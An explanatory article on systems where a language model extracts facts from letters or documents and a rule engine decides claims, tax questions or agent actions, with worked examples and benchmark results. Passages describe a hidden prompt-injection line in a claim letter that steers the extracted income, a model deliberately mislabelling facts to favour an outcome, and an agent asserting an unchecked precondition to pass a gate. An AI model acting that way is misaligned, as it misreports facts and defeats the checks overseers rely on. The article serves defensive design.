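# When a language model supplies the facts that a rule engine decides on

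## How a language model and a rule engine share a decision

Many organisations use written rules to decide cases, such as who gets a benefit, what a passenger pays for a second suitcase, or whether a clerk may approve a refund. The cases arrive as letters, emails and conversations. One common way to automate these decisions is to divide the work between two programs. A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to read and write language, reads the case and reports facts about it. A rule engine (or policy engine) then decides the case by applying fixed, written rules to those facts, and it always returns the same answer for the same facts. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026), a paper about witnesses whose incentives conflict with accuracy, summarises this division as "the model reads, code decides". The weak point is the handover of facts. The engine cannot check whether they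 are true, so it can apply every rule correctly and still reach the wrong decision.

The rule half of the design is much older than the language model. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the translation of a large part of the 1981 act into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. To determine whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984, the program worked backwards through the act and prompted the user for facts such as when Peter was born, whether he was born in the UK and who his father was. Its answer followed from the rules and those replies, so it would have processed a wrong reply in the same way as a right one. COHUBICOL's later review, *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, notes that the system was a proof of concept and that a user's reading of a vague term such as "good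 character" might differ from a court's. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) traces similar encodings of law in Canada and the United States. In the newer systems, a language model supplies the answers that a person used to type in.

### Why split the work at all

The standard argument for combining the two is that language models interpret free text flexibly but apply rules inconsistently, while rule engines apply rules exactly but need structured input. In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) make this argument and test eleven models on three tasks: spotting hearsay under US evidence rules, judging whether a scientific abstract applies a method to a problem, and checking statements about who may join a clinical trial. In the key comparison, the model extracted facts to the same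 specification in both arms, and then either a rule engine or the model itself drew the conclusion. The average F1, a score that balances missed positives against false alarms, was 79.8% with the engine and 70.1% without it. Showing the model a few examples and asking for the answer directly gave 75.2%, which was better than having it extract the facts and then decide.

The gap varied a lot by task. It reached 19.9 points on clinical trials, but one condition there was whether the statement followed from the trial's criteria, which is nearly the question itself. Much of that gain probably came from preventing the model from reversing its own answer. The engine added less than a point on hearsay, because the hard part is reading the evidence and only the model does that.

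A model that applies all the rules itself can also become less accurate as an interview gets longer. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) ran synthetic intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions. Such a model was right in at least 58 of 60 runs at each length up to 48 questions, but in only 39 of 60 at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. When rules chose each step and the model only phrased questions and judged answers, all 770 runs were right.

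Less of this holds for current models than the older papers suggest. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found that some of the apparent failures were faults in the tests. One scorer for tax questions deleted decimal points, which turned an answer of $259,487.13 into 25,948,713. The scorer, which allows an error of about 10%, had accepted only 8 or 9 of the 96 responses from each of three models. After Xiao and Cai repaired it, the scorer accepted 87 to 91 of the same responses. On another set of 300 tax cases, the three models matched the answer key on 220 to 261 after one correction to the key.

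Language models are less reliable when the rules are hard. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) returned to the British Nationality Act and reports that frontier models were 100% accurate on 43 straightforward eligibility scenarios but made errors once exceptions were nested inside other exceptions. *DeonticBench* (2026), a collection of 6,232 long tasks on taxes, baggage, immigration and housing law, reports weak results on its difficult subsets. For a short, plain rule, the engine may not be worth having. Handschuh and colleagues make the same point, reporting that on a clean review of five documents, a model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost 0.28 cents a run instead of 0.72. The case for an engine is strongest when the rules are long or nested, or when someone will later need to check how the decision was made.

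### One claim, stage by stage

Under the rules of an invented heating allowance, a claimant who lives in the district of Eastbrook qualifies if their gross income is £1,500 a month or less. The one exception is that the income limit does not apply to anyone who cares for a disabled person for at least 35 hours a week.

Somebody first encodes the rules, once, for all future claims:

`grant if lives_in_district and (gross_monthly_income <= 1500 or weekly_care_hours >= 35)`

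Each condition in a rule is a predicate, a statement that is true or false of a given case. A legal expert or another model can encode the rules. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had a language model write the program from the policy text and reused it for every query.

The next stage is the schema, which lists the fields, types and permitted values that the facts must fit. Here it has three fields: residence (yes or no), gross monthly income in pounds, and weekly hours of care.

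Then a claim arrives, and fact extraction begins. This is the step in which the model turns text into the fields the engine reads. The letter runs:

> I have lived in Eastbrook since March, in a rented flat. The bakery pays me £1,380 a month after £190 in tax and insurance. I also look after my mother, who is disabled, for about ten hours a week.

In Nair and colleagues' pipeline, the model that extracts the facts receives the schema but never the full policy. On airline baggage questions, this cut the text processed per query from about 11,700 tokens (word fragments) to about 1,200. Handschuh and colleagues require the model to support every value it extracts with a verbatim quotation, and a separate program checks that the quotation appears in the source.

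Finally, the engine runs, and the system returns a decision with a log of the conditions the engine tested. The table shows one run on a correct reading of the letter and another with one field changed.

| | Correct reading | One field misread |
|---|---|---|
| `lives_in_district` | yes | yes |
| `gross_monthly_income` | 1,570 | 1,380 |
| `weekly_care_hours` | 10 | 10 |
| Residence rule | met | met |
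| Income limit | not met | met |
| Carer exception | not met | not met |
| **Decision** | **refuse** | **grant** |

The model has taken take-home pay for gross pay. The logic in the right-hand log is still valid, since 1,380 is below 1,500. The value also has the right type, and the words "£1,380 a month" appear in the letter, so a quotation check passes too. Handschuh and colleagues list "plausible but wrong" as the one kind of failure that nobody can detect from the model's reply. Sadowski and Chudziak make the fair point that since the engine never varies, any variation must come from extraction, and a reviewer can check the extracted facts one by one. But to catch this error, someone must first suspect the case, then go back to the letter and notice the £190.

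Income is the decisive fact in this claim because reversing it, with everything else fixed, changes the correct decision. Whether a fact is decisive depends on the rest of the case. If the claimant had cared for her mother for 40 hours a week, the same misreading would not have changed the decision, because the claim would have succeeded under the exception anyway. The number of wrong fields is therefore a poor guide to the number of wrong decisions, though formal analysis can bound the relationship between the two.

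The direction of the error also matters. Granting this claim is a fail-open error, in which the engine allows or grants what it should refuse. In a fail-closed error, the engine refuses what it should allow or grant. For example, another claimant might earn too much for the ordinary limit but does care for a parent for 40 hours a week, and mentions the caring only in passing. If the model leaves the field empty, the engine finds no exception and refuses the claim.

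That outcome depends on how the engine treats missing facts. Sergot and colleagues mostly treated an exception as absent when the program could not show that it applied. In the allowance, the exception helps the claimant, so she loses the money if a fact supporting it is missing. But one exception in the nationality act takes citizenship away, so the same default would grant citizenship to someone who should not have it. An engine can instead abstain by treating a missing fact as unknown and passing the case to a person. This would not help with the claim in the table, where every field has a value.

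### The same design as a gate

In the second form of the design, the rule engine controls an agent's actions. An agent is a language model that acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software that give an operation's name and its arguments, the values it uses. The rule engine serves as a gate that allows or blocks each call before it runs. Handschuh and colleagues call this form "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose" and the document-reading form "Model as Sensor". In their example program, the agent may look up a university's admission requirements and report them, but if it proposes to send the applicant an offer, the gate blocks the action.

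Suppose the Eastbrook office has an agent that pays approved claims. It issues this call:

`pay_allowance(claim=4417, amount=240, income_checked=true)`

The gate allows payments of up to £300 if someone has checked the claimant's income. The facts it uses are the arguments the model filled in when it composed the call, so there is no separate extraction step.

These values are not equally risky. The amount is safe to rely on because the payment system will pay exactly the £240 that the gate inspected. The entry `income_checked=true` is riskier because it reports an earlier event, and the model is its only source. If no check took place, the gate still lets the payment through and records that the rule was properly applied. When nothing in the model's context supports such a value, it is an ungrounded argument, even if it happens to be right. The risk of the claim number is between the two.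 The number determines who gets the money, but the gate cannot verify from it that 4417 is the claim the agent was supposed to pay.

Both forms differ from a system in which the model makes the decision itself. Nair and colleagues call that approach policy-as-prompt, where the developer puts the whole policy into the model's instructions and takes its verdict as the result. Jurayj and colleagues compare three arrangements for tax questions. The model can calculate the tax directly, write both the rules and the facts of the case as a program, or write only the facts and use rules that experts have encoded. Only the third arrangement has an engine with fixed rules. In the second, the engine runs rules that the model wrote for that case.

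*AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025), an essay on access to sensitive data, argues against letting the model decide, because an instruction in a prompt is only guidance. It recommends that one component evaluate the policy and another enforce the result, both before any data reaches the model. This seems right for the essay's setting, where the service evaluates the request before it builds the prompt, so the decision does not depend on anything the model writes. In the Eastbrook office, however, the model's output is the engine's input, and moving the rules out of the prompt does not remove that dependence.

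The schema can also leave the decision to the model, which is supposed only to report facts. If a field records whether a message is harmful, and the only rule is to block harmful messages, the model decides the case by filling in the field. Nair and colleagues saw this with workplace-conduct rules, where the pipeline and the plain prompt both scored between 0.93 and 0.97 and the engine did not consistently improve the results.

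### Wrong rules are a different problem

A decision can also be wrong because the rules were encoded incorrectly. If the encoder typed 1,800 instead of 1,500, the engine would mishandle every claimant between the two figures in the same way, and one correction would fix all of those cases. A wrong fact usually affects only one case and does not mean there is an error in the program.

Wrong rules can also go unnoticed when they produce the right answer. Xiao and Cai describe a reference program from DeonticBench for a taxpayer, Alice, who supports her father, Bob. The law allows $2,000 for each of them. The program counts Bob twice and Alice not at all, but it passes the test because the total is still the correct $4,000.

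Misread facts and gaps in the encoded rules are easy to confuse in test scores. Nair and colleagues' pipeline had an accuracy of 0.31 on income tax with each of four extracting models, which ranged from 8 billion to 120 billion parameters. If misread facts were the main problem, one would expect the models that extract facts more accurately to score higher. The identical scores suggest that something else limits accuracy, and the team says that some of its encoded policies have known gaps. Errors in the answer key may also explain a little of the low accuracy, since Xiao and Cai had to correct 27 of the 300 answers in that tax set.

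The schema can also cause errors. If its author had named the field `income` without specifying gross or net, £1,380 would be a reasonable answer. The error would show up as a wrong fact in the log, but fixing it would mean changing the schema.

### Three origins of a wrong fact

Go back to the 1,380 in the Eastbrook claim. It could have got there in three ways.

The model may simply have misread the letter, taking a monthly sum next to the word "pays" and missing the deductions. Most of the obvious remedies, such as clearer field descriptions or a second reader, address this kind of accidental error.

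An outsider may have steered the model. The usual method is prompt injection, text that an outsider places in a model's input to change what the model does or reports. A line in pale grey type at the foot of the letter could instruct any software reading it to record the gross income as 1,380. Hidden commands are not always necessary, either. *Persuaded, Not Informed* deals with a failure of persuasion, and its remedy is to have the model extract facts and let code compute the verdict. Where the facts already sit in database rows, the design leaves the extractor out. That protects the verdict, but a fact that has to come out of an interested party's own text is still exposed to that party. (A claimant who plainly lies about her pay is a separate case. The model then reports the letter accurately, and the office has an ordinary fraud on its hands.)

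The model may also make motivated errors, which are wrong or shifted reports that vary with the outcome it favours, whether or not it intends them. In strategic mislabelling, the deliberate version, the model has the correct figure, 1,570, but reports 1,380 because of the decision that will follow. Hiding the policy from the model may not prevent this, because a field called `gross_monthly_income` on a benefit claim makes it fairly easy to guess whether a low number helps or hurts the claim.

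All three causes leave the same entry in the log, and the engine treats it the same way. Even a long run of errors in one direction does little to identify the cause. A model that confuses take-home pay with gross pay will always report too low an income, which favours a grant, so its errors look like those of a model biased towards claimants. Telling the causes apart requires changing the conditions and running the case again. Removing the grey line tests whether it steered the model. To test for bias, one can leave the letter unchanged but make a low income count against the claim. A confused model will still write 1,380, while a model that favours the claimant should stop. The cause affects the choice of remedy. A second model may well catch a misreading, but it will read the same grey line at the foot of the page, and it may share the bias if it comes from the same developer.

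## What formal analysis says about correct rules applied to wrong facts

A rule engine guarantees only that it applies the encoded rules to the facts it receives. Let `d` be the encoded rules, `x` the true facts of a case and `x′` the facts the model reported. The engine always returns `d(x′)`, but the right decision is `d(x)` if the rules are encoded correctly. In the Eastbrook claim, the engine returned a grant when `d(x)` was a refusal.

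### The case for exact execution

The guarantee is worth having all the same, and *Confidently Wrong* makes the best case for it. Some of its hardest tests use chained exceptions. Under an invented statute on spacecraft crews, an applicant needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. Anyone aged 60 or over is exempt, unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. An engine can run the whole chain as one formula:

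`ready if (hours >= 500 and licence) or (age >= 60 and not orbital) or hours >= 1000`

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 read the statute and the details of each applicant and got 61 of 68 cases right. All seven errors were wrongful refusals. The team ran those seven cases ten times each, and the model never got one right. A prompt that told the model to consider every exemption separately cut the wrongful refusals to four but also produced 20 wrongful approvals.

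Within weeks, most of Opus 4.6's errors had gone. In April, with the same model name and prompt, it got 67 of 68 right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. Newer models do well on related logic. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave six models rule sets with negations nested eight deep and told them how to interpret "not". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors on the main set, but three smaller open-weight models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the interpretation.

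So the argument from accuracy is fading, at least for the best models. The argument from stability holds up better. A regulator who approves an encoded rule set in March will get the same decisions from the same facts in April, and nobody can promise that of a model whose behaviour changes under an unchanged name. (The engine's own perfect score deserves little weight, because the benchmark compares it with the same formal rules that it runs. The paper's three authors also all work for Aethis, the company that makes the engine.)

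*Confidently Wrong* divides the work into finding the legal text, encoding it as rules and executing the rules. It argues that, because execution is exact, trust depends only on the quality of the encoding.

### Where the case facts come from

All three of those steps concern the rules, not the facts about the applicant. In the main benchmark, the engine received those facts as typed fields that somebody had already filled in. The paper lists this as a limitation, noting that a production system must also extract facts from documents and that extraction introduces its own errors. Errors can therefore enter such a system in at least two places, the rules and the extracted facts.

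The paper also reports a test on nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning problems, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each text and filled in the fields. The pipeline got 900 of 949 cases right, more than any of three models answering alone, although much of its lead over GPT-5.4 came from a prompt format that suited GPT-5.4 badly. The engine executed its rules correctly even in the 49 cases the pipeline got wrong. Of those, 46 came from tasks with a single-clause rule, where the paper concedes that accuracy mostly reflects the extracting model's judgement.

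On 94 hearsay questions, the team also kept the same engine but changed the model that extracted the facts. Accuracy was 90.4% with Sonnet 4.6 and 86.2% with Opus 4.7. Opus was better at answering the questions directly, so skill at legal reasoning did not fully carry over to filling in fields. The gap is only four cases, but because the rules were fixed, only the extracted facts could have caused it.

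### Which facts can change a decision

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) formally define a decisive fact in *Hallucination as Exploit*. They study agents that act on screenshots, documents and web pages, behind a gate that can allow an action, block it or ask the user. A predicate is "action-critical" if flipping it changes the correct decision while the user's instruction and the policy stay fixed. The same test works for any rule engine. Fact `i` is decisive in case `x` if reversing it changes the decision `d(x)`.

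The heating allowance rule is `residence and (low_income or carer)`. The claimant in the letter meets the residence condition, but she does not have a low income and is not a carer. An error about either her income or her carer status would turn the refusal into a grant, so both facts are decisive. Residence is not, because she would be refused even if it were recorded wrongly.

A reviewer who has only the reported facts can still work out which ones to check for a single error that changed the decision. If exactly one fact is wrong, the reported case and the true case differ only in that fact, so it is decisive in one whenever it is decisive in the other. The office can therefore calculate the decisive facts from the log and check only those. In the misread claim, residence and income are decisive on the logged facts, and checking income uncovers the mistake.

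This method can miss errors that occur in pairs. For example, a claimant might live outside the district, earn too much and care for nobody. Changing any one of these facts would not qualify her for the allowance, so none of them is decisive, but a false address and a false income together would qualify her. Random misreadings seldom combine this way, but someone trying to get the allowance can deliberately supply both false facts.

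Zhang and colleagues call the resulting failure "hallucination-to-action conversion". It occurs when an unsupported claim takes the place of a precondition for an action and changes what the agent does. A claim is unsupported if it is false, if the fact is absent, or if it rests only on untrusted content, so even a true claim can be unsupported. The entry `income_checked=true` in the Eastbrook payment call is an example if nobody checked the income.

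### A ceiling on wrongful approvals

In the design that Zhang and colleagues propose, the model may suggest an action but cannot vouch for the facts behind it. Separate checkers, such as a text-recognition program or a parser that reads a page's code, issue a certificate for each predicate. The gate allows the action only if every predicate on that action's required list has a certificate. An unsupported claim can then lead to a wrongful allow in only three ways:

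- The required list omits a decisive predicate.
- A fault in the implementation lets the action bypass the gate.
- A checker accepts a predicate that has no support.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, because adding them up counts any overlap more than once. This is the union bound, and here it gives:

`P(wrongful allow) ≤ P(omission) + P(bypass) + sum of false-acceptance rates`

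The sum covers the predicates on the list that lack support. Suppose the Eastbrook payment gate has a 3% chance of omitting a decisive predicate and a 0.1% chance of a bypass. Two predicates lack support. One is that claim 4417 is the right claim, which the checker would wrongly accept 1% of the time. The other is that someone checked the income, which it would wrongly accept 2% of the time. The ceiling is 0.03 + 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.061, or 6.1%, whether or not the faults are independent. Almost half of this total comes from omissions in the required list, which better reading would not reduce, so some effort should go into the list itself.

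For this gate, the ceiling is higher than it needs to be. The gate requires every predicate, so the payment goes through only if the checkers wrongly accept both unsupported predicates. That cannot happen more often than the rarer of the two errors, so the ceiling drops to 0.03 + 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.041. The full sum applies when a rule offers alternatives. For example, a claimant who is over the income limit and is not a carer could receive the heating allowance if the checkers wrongly accepted either predicate.

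A false-acceptance rate of 2% on ordinary letters doesn't predict the rate on letters written to fool the checker. The bound also covers only fail-open errors, in which the gate allows a payment it should have blocked, so it would be zero for a gate that blocked every payment, including valid ones.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a decision uses eight facts and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are right is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so roughly one case in seven contains at least one wrong fact.

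The independence assumption matters less than one might expect. If the errors never fell in the same case, 84% of cases would be free of them, compared with 98% if they all fell in the same few cases, such as those with an illegible scan. Assuming independence gives a result close to the lower figure.

The share of wrong decisions may be far lower than one in seven, because only errors in decisive facts change the decision. If two of the eight facts are decisive, the chance of an error in at least one of them is about 4%. The number of decisive facts depends on the rule and the claimant. The table assumes that the rule requires all eight conditions and that the model is as likely to report a met condition as unmet as it is to report an unmet condition as met.

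| Claimant's true position | Decisive facts | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all eight conditions | 8 | 14.9% (wrongly refused) |
| Fails one condition | 1 | 1.7% (wrongly granted) |
| Fails two conditions | 0 | 0.04% (wrongly granted) |

Eligible people fare far worse than the office does, even though the model and its error rate are the same for both. An auditor who sampled only approved claims would find very few errors.

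For amounts, whether an error changes the decision also depends on its size and on how far the true amount is from the limit. The Eastbrook claimant grosses £1,570, but the model reported her pay after £190 of deductions. With the same deductions, that mistake changes the decision only for claimants who gross more than £1,500 and no more than £1,690, and only if income is decisive for them. Suppose the model makes the mistake in 5% of letters. If 8% of claimants are in that group, 0.4% of claims are decided wrongly. In a district where wages cluster around the limit and 40% of claimants are in the group, 2% are. An accuracy score from one caseload may therefore poorly predict how many decisions will be wrong in another.

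Executing rules exactly does not protect against wrong facts. *Confidently Wrong* reports a harder set of 20 insurance cases, all of which the engine got right, while Claude Opus 4.7 missed one about a £499 million project, just below a £500 million threshold. But if the extracting model had read £499 million as £500 million, the engine would have applied the threshold exactly and put the project on the wrong side of it.

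### When a missing fact counts as false

A model can also leave a fact out, and the result then depends on how the engine handles "not". Many engines use negation as failure, in which "not p" holds whenever the engine cannot show that p is true. Suppose Eastbrook excludes anyone whose employer already pays them a fuel grant:

`grant if lives_in_district and low_income and not employer_fuel_grant`

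A claimant mentions her fuel grant on the second page, but the model skips the line. The engine finds no fuel grant, so the "not" condition holds and the office pays. Unlike the overlooked hours of caring, the missing fact counted against the claim, so omitting it led to approval. The rules that allow this error are those of the form "grant unless disqualified".

The designers of the 1986 British Nationality Act program made this assumption knowingly. COHUBICOL explains that they thought it safe because legislation often lists every case in which a condition holds, and that ordinary negation would have required a more general and less efficient logic. Such lists are a good reason to trust that the rules are complete, but not that the facts are, because a letter does not list every fact about its writer.

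Research on access control, the rules that decide who may open which file, offers a test for this weakness. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) calls a policy resistant if adding information to an allowed request always leaves it allowed. One of its example policies bars Austrians from a document and admits everyone else. This policy is not resistant, because it refuses a person with French and Austrian nationality but admits the same person if the request omits the Austrian nationality. A policy that admits the French and refuses everyone else is resistant. The paper's software automatically searches for a counterexample or a proof, though it does not always find one in reasonable time. The paper is mainly concerned with users who hide information, but the definition does not depend on why a fact is missing, so it also applies when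 a language model omits one.

Policies can also be designed so that hiding a fact gives an attacker no advantage. Crampton and Morisset's *PTaCL* (2011) proves this for policies built from certain operators. One condition is that removing information never makes a test in the policy more likely to match. Another is that the system allows a request only when "allow" is the sole possible outcome.

Resistance protects against facts the model omits, but not against facts it invents. The policy that admits French people will also admit anyone the model wrongly reports as French. Eastbrook could rewrite its exclusion to require a positive entry, `no_fuel_grant_confirmed=true`, so that an overlooked line would do no harm. But the model could still fill in that entry without any confirmation.

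An engine can instead treat the missing fact as unknown, but a logic with a third truth value does not do this by itself. Bao and colleagues compare four standard readings of "not", one of which includes the value "undefined". All four agree unless the rules form a loop, as when A holds if B does not and B holds if A does not. A missing fact forms no loop, so it comes out false under all four. The rule author therefore has to provide for unknown facts explicitly. The system in *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) can reason through both possibilities when evidence is lacking, and it lets the rule author record explicit evidence that something is false. If both possibilities lead to the same decision, nobody needs to find the missing fact.

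Sometimes a fact's absence from the evidence does justify a negative answer. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) instructs its models to give one only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. A full register of this year's fuel grants would meet that standard for Eastbrook, but last year's register or the claimant's letter would not.

### Several checkers and one source

Adding checkers and requiring all of them to accept a fact can reduce false acceptances. If their errors are independent, the combined false-acceptance rate is the product of their separate rates. For example, if two checkers each wrongly accept 2% of unsupported facts, both accept 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%, of them. Adding checkers also causes more fail-closed errors, because any one checker can block a supported fact.

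Zhang and colleagues state this product bound for checkers that are pairwise independent, meaning that the errors of any two are unrelated. That is enough for two checkers, but for three or more, the errors must be mutually independent. With three checkers that each fail 2% of the time, the product is 0.0008%. If they are only pairwise independent, the third could still fail every time the other two fail together, which would make the combined rate 0.04%, or 50 times higher.

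A shared cause of failure is worse. Suppose that half of each checker's 2% failure rate comes from forged payslips that fool both, and the rest from unrelated errors. Both now fail in slightly more than 1% of cases, about 25 times the product of their individual rates. Without any assumption about independence, the only guarantee is that the combined rate is no higher than the lowest single rate, so the second checker may add nothing.

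An attacker will look for this situation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound no longer applies if one adversary controls a page's code, its visible image, its accessibility data and the record of its origin. Independent checkers also don't help if the attacker can fool each one separately. In one of their tests, two unprotected checkers each accepted every forgery, so the product of their acceptance rates was 1 and all 100 attacks got through.

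Asking where each checker gets its information is more useful than counting checkers. Two models that read the Eastbrook letter rely on the same source. The bakery's payroll record is a separate source, unless the claimant also keeps that record.

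## Tax-law benchmarks and the cost of misread facts

The 2% error rates in those calculations are illustrative. Measuring a real rate requires a set of cases with an answer key for both the facts and the decision. Such a set has existed for US tax law since 2020.

### Nine statutes and 376 cases

SARA (Statutory Reasoning Assessment) is a set of 376 short tax cases based on simplified versions of nine sections of the federal tax code. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme introduced it in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) and translated every statute, case and question into Prolog by hand. In 276 cases, the task is to judge whether a claim is correct, such as that a certain section applies to a taxpayer named Bob in 2015. In the other 100, it is to calculate how much tax someone owes. According to *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*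 (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023), running the Prolog version gives the right answer every time.

Researchers call facts and rules "gold" when human experts have encoded them as an answer key. SARA's gold facts and gold rules always produce the correct answer when used together, so a researcher can keep the rules, swap in facts that a language model extracted, and trace any wrong answer to errors in those facts. Nair and colleagues could not do this in their tax test because their encoded rules had gaps.

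Not every translation error is a misreading, though. The gold rules accept facts in only one form. In SARA's Prolog, a son is the "agent" of the relationship and his parent is the "patient". If Bob is Alice's son and the model swaps the two roles, the engine will treat Alice as Bob's son, even though the model may have understood the sentence correctly. The model must also translate the question. If it asks for Alice's 2016 tax instead of her 2017 tax, the engine will return the wrong figure even when the facts and rules are correct.

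Holzenberger and Van Durme made the first attempt at this experiment in 2023, before models like GPT-4 were in wide use. They used older language-processing models to extract the facts and ran the results through Prolog. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) summarise that work in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, writing that models adapted to legal text helped, but the extraction still missed critical items such as dates and sums of money, which made the answers less accurate.

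### From one misread fact to a tax bill

*Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) gives a SARA case small enough to work by hand. Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob earned nothing, and they filed separate returns. Alice's correct tax bill is $6,621.

If the model's only error is to record a joint return, the engine uses a larger standard deduction and a different rate schedule.

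| | Separate returns (correct) | Joint return (misread) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $39,212 | $39,212 |
| Standard deduction | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Two exemptions | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Taxable income | $32,212 | $29,212 |
| Rate | $2,767.50 plus 28% of the amount over $18,450 | 15% |
| **Tax** | **$6,621** | **$4,382** |

The bill is now $2,239 too low, and as in the Eastbrook claim, the engine's working is valid throughout.

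### Direct answers against extracted facts

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on SARA in two ways. In the direct test, the model read the statutes and the case and gave its own answer. In the engine test, the model wrote the facts in Prolog, and the engine applied the gold rules. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

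| Model | Tax amounts, direct | Tax amounts, engine | Yes-or-no, direct | Yes-or-no, engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.3 | 71.9 | 83.7 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.2 | 85.4 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| o4-mini | 59.4 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 89.7 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3 | 87.5 | 94.9 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 93.8 | 85.7 |

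All twelve models did better with the engine on tax amounts, by 1 to 72 points, but worse on yes-or-no questions, by 1.5 to 12 points.

When the engine calculated the tax, the models were almost equally accurate on tax amounts. GPT-4o could extract the facts of a case nearly as well as models that were far better at working out the tax. But even the best two models in this comparison failed on one case in eight, and with gold facts they would have failed on none. *DeonticBench* reports that the average SARA tax case is only 83 tokens long, about the length of a short paragraph. As in the earlier eight-fact calculation, a small error rate per fact is enough to cause this many failures.

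The loss on yes-or-no questions has a clear location. Of these cases, 100 require a calculation, such as whether Alice's total exemption is $4,000. Another 172 require only legal concepts, such as whether someone counts as a dependent. (The remaining four served as examples.) Averaging the detailed results over twelve models gives this picture:

| Yes-or-no cases | Direct | Engine |
|---|---|---|
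| With a calculation | 93% | 94% |
| Concepts only | 89% | 79% |

Nearly all of the loss is in the conceptual cases, where every model did worse with the engine. Kordjamshidi and colleagues suggest that the reasoning in these cases is simple enough for the models to do themselves. That explains why the engine doesn't help, but not why the models do worse with it. The cause must be in the translation, and one possible cause, judging from their prompts, is that some SARA cases state a legal conclusion outright, for example that Bob "satisfies section 152(c)(1)". A model answering directly can use that sentence as it is. In the engine test, the model must recognise that this is a rare case where it should assert a legal conclusion as a fact, and write it in exactly the form the rules require. If it leaves the conclusion out, the engine treats it as false.

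Mistranslated questions may also explain some of the loss. The paper says the model translates the question along with the case, but in the prompts it prints, the model is told to produce only facts, so it is unclear who wrote the queries. I give this explanation little weight because the calculation cases also have varied claims and show no loss.

 The engine's 79% may also flatter the extraction, because the "no" it usually gives when a fact is missing is sometimes the right answer.

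### Have the models seen the test before?

SARA has been public for years, and OpenAI used it to demonstrate GPT-4 at launch. Models may therefore have been trained on its cases, which would inflate their direct scores.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues first checked this with a quiz. Each question offers four versions of a SARA case and a fifth option, "none". In the first round, all four versions are paraphrases with a few words changed, which reveals the positions that a model rarely picks. In the second round, the original text sits in one of those positions. The score corrects for chance:

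`contamination = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)`

Here `p_o` is how often the model picks the original, and `p_e` is how often it picks the same position when the original is absent. If a model picks the original 90% of the time, and picks that position 5% of the time when the original is absent, the score is 0.85 / 0.95, or about 89%. The lowest estimates were 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 67.1% for GPT-5.2 and 24.5% for GPT-4o.

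Models that scored high on the quiz also tended to do well when they answered directly, but quiz scores had little connection to results with the engine. This is weak evidence that the models answered from memory, because newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen the data, and a model can recognise a text without remembering its answer. The team accepts that the correlation does not establish a cause.

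Their second test, SARA+, is more informative. They changed numbers in the rules, numbers in the cases (by up to 30%), or both, then ran the altered Prolog to get new answers. A model that relies on memory should do worse on these versions. The table again averages the results over twelve models.

| | Original | Rules and cases changed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no with a calculation, direct | 93% | 78% |
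| Yes-or-no with a calculation, engine | 94% | 92% |
| Tax amounts, direct | 58% | 50% |
| Tax amounts, engine | 83% | 80% |

GPT-5 fell from 98% to 73% on the yes-or-no calculations when it answered directly, but stayed at 95% with the engine. The false claims in the altered cases are only 1–5% away from the correct tax, which makes them hard to spot. This cannot fully explain the drop, because the average for direct answers also fell to 83% when the team changed only the rules and kept the original claims. Paraphrasing the conceptual cases made almost no difference to either method.

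The engine results were not stable for every model. On tax amounts, o4-mini dropped from 85% to 69% when the rules changed but the text did not. The paper does not explain the drop. It may be variation between runs, or some facts that o4-mini had wrong all along may have started to affect the result under the new thresholds. If the second explanation is right, an extractor that looks reliable this year could start producing wrong decisions after a change in the law, even if it extracts facts as accurately as before.

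### Declining to answer, and asking twice

Jurayj and colleagues used the 100 SARA tax cases to test two forms of abstention. In the first, the system passes a case to a tax professional if the Prolog program crashes, gives output in the wrong format or runs for more than ten seconds. The second is stricter: the model also produces two separate answers, and the system abstains unless they match. An answer counts as right only if it is correct to the nearest dollar.

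Each cell below gives the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model | Model writes rules and facts | Gold rules, one sample | Gold rules, two samples must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 | 73 / 9 / 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 | 20 / 3 / 77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 | 81 / 5 / 14 |
| o3 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 | 74 / 8 / 18 |
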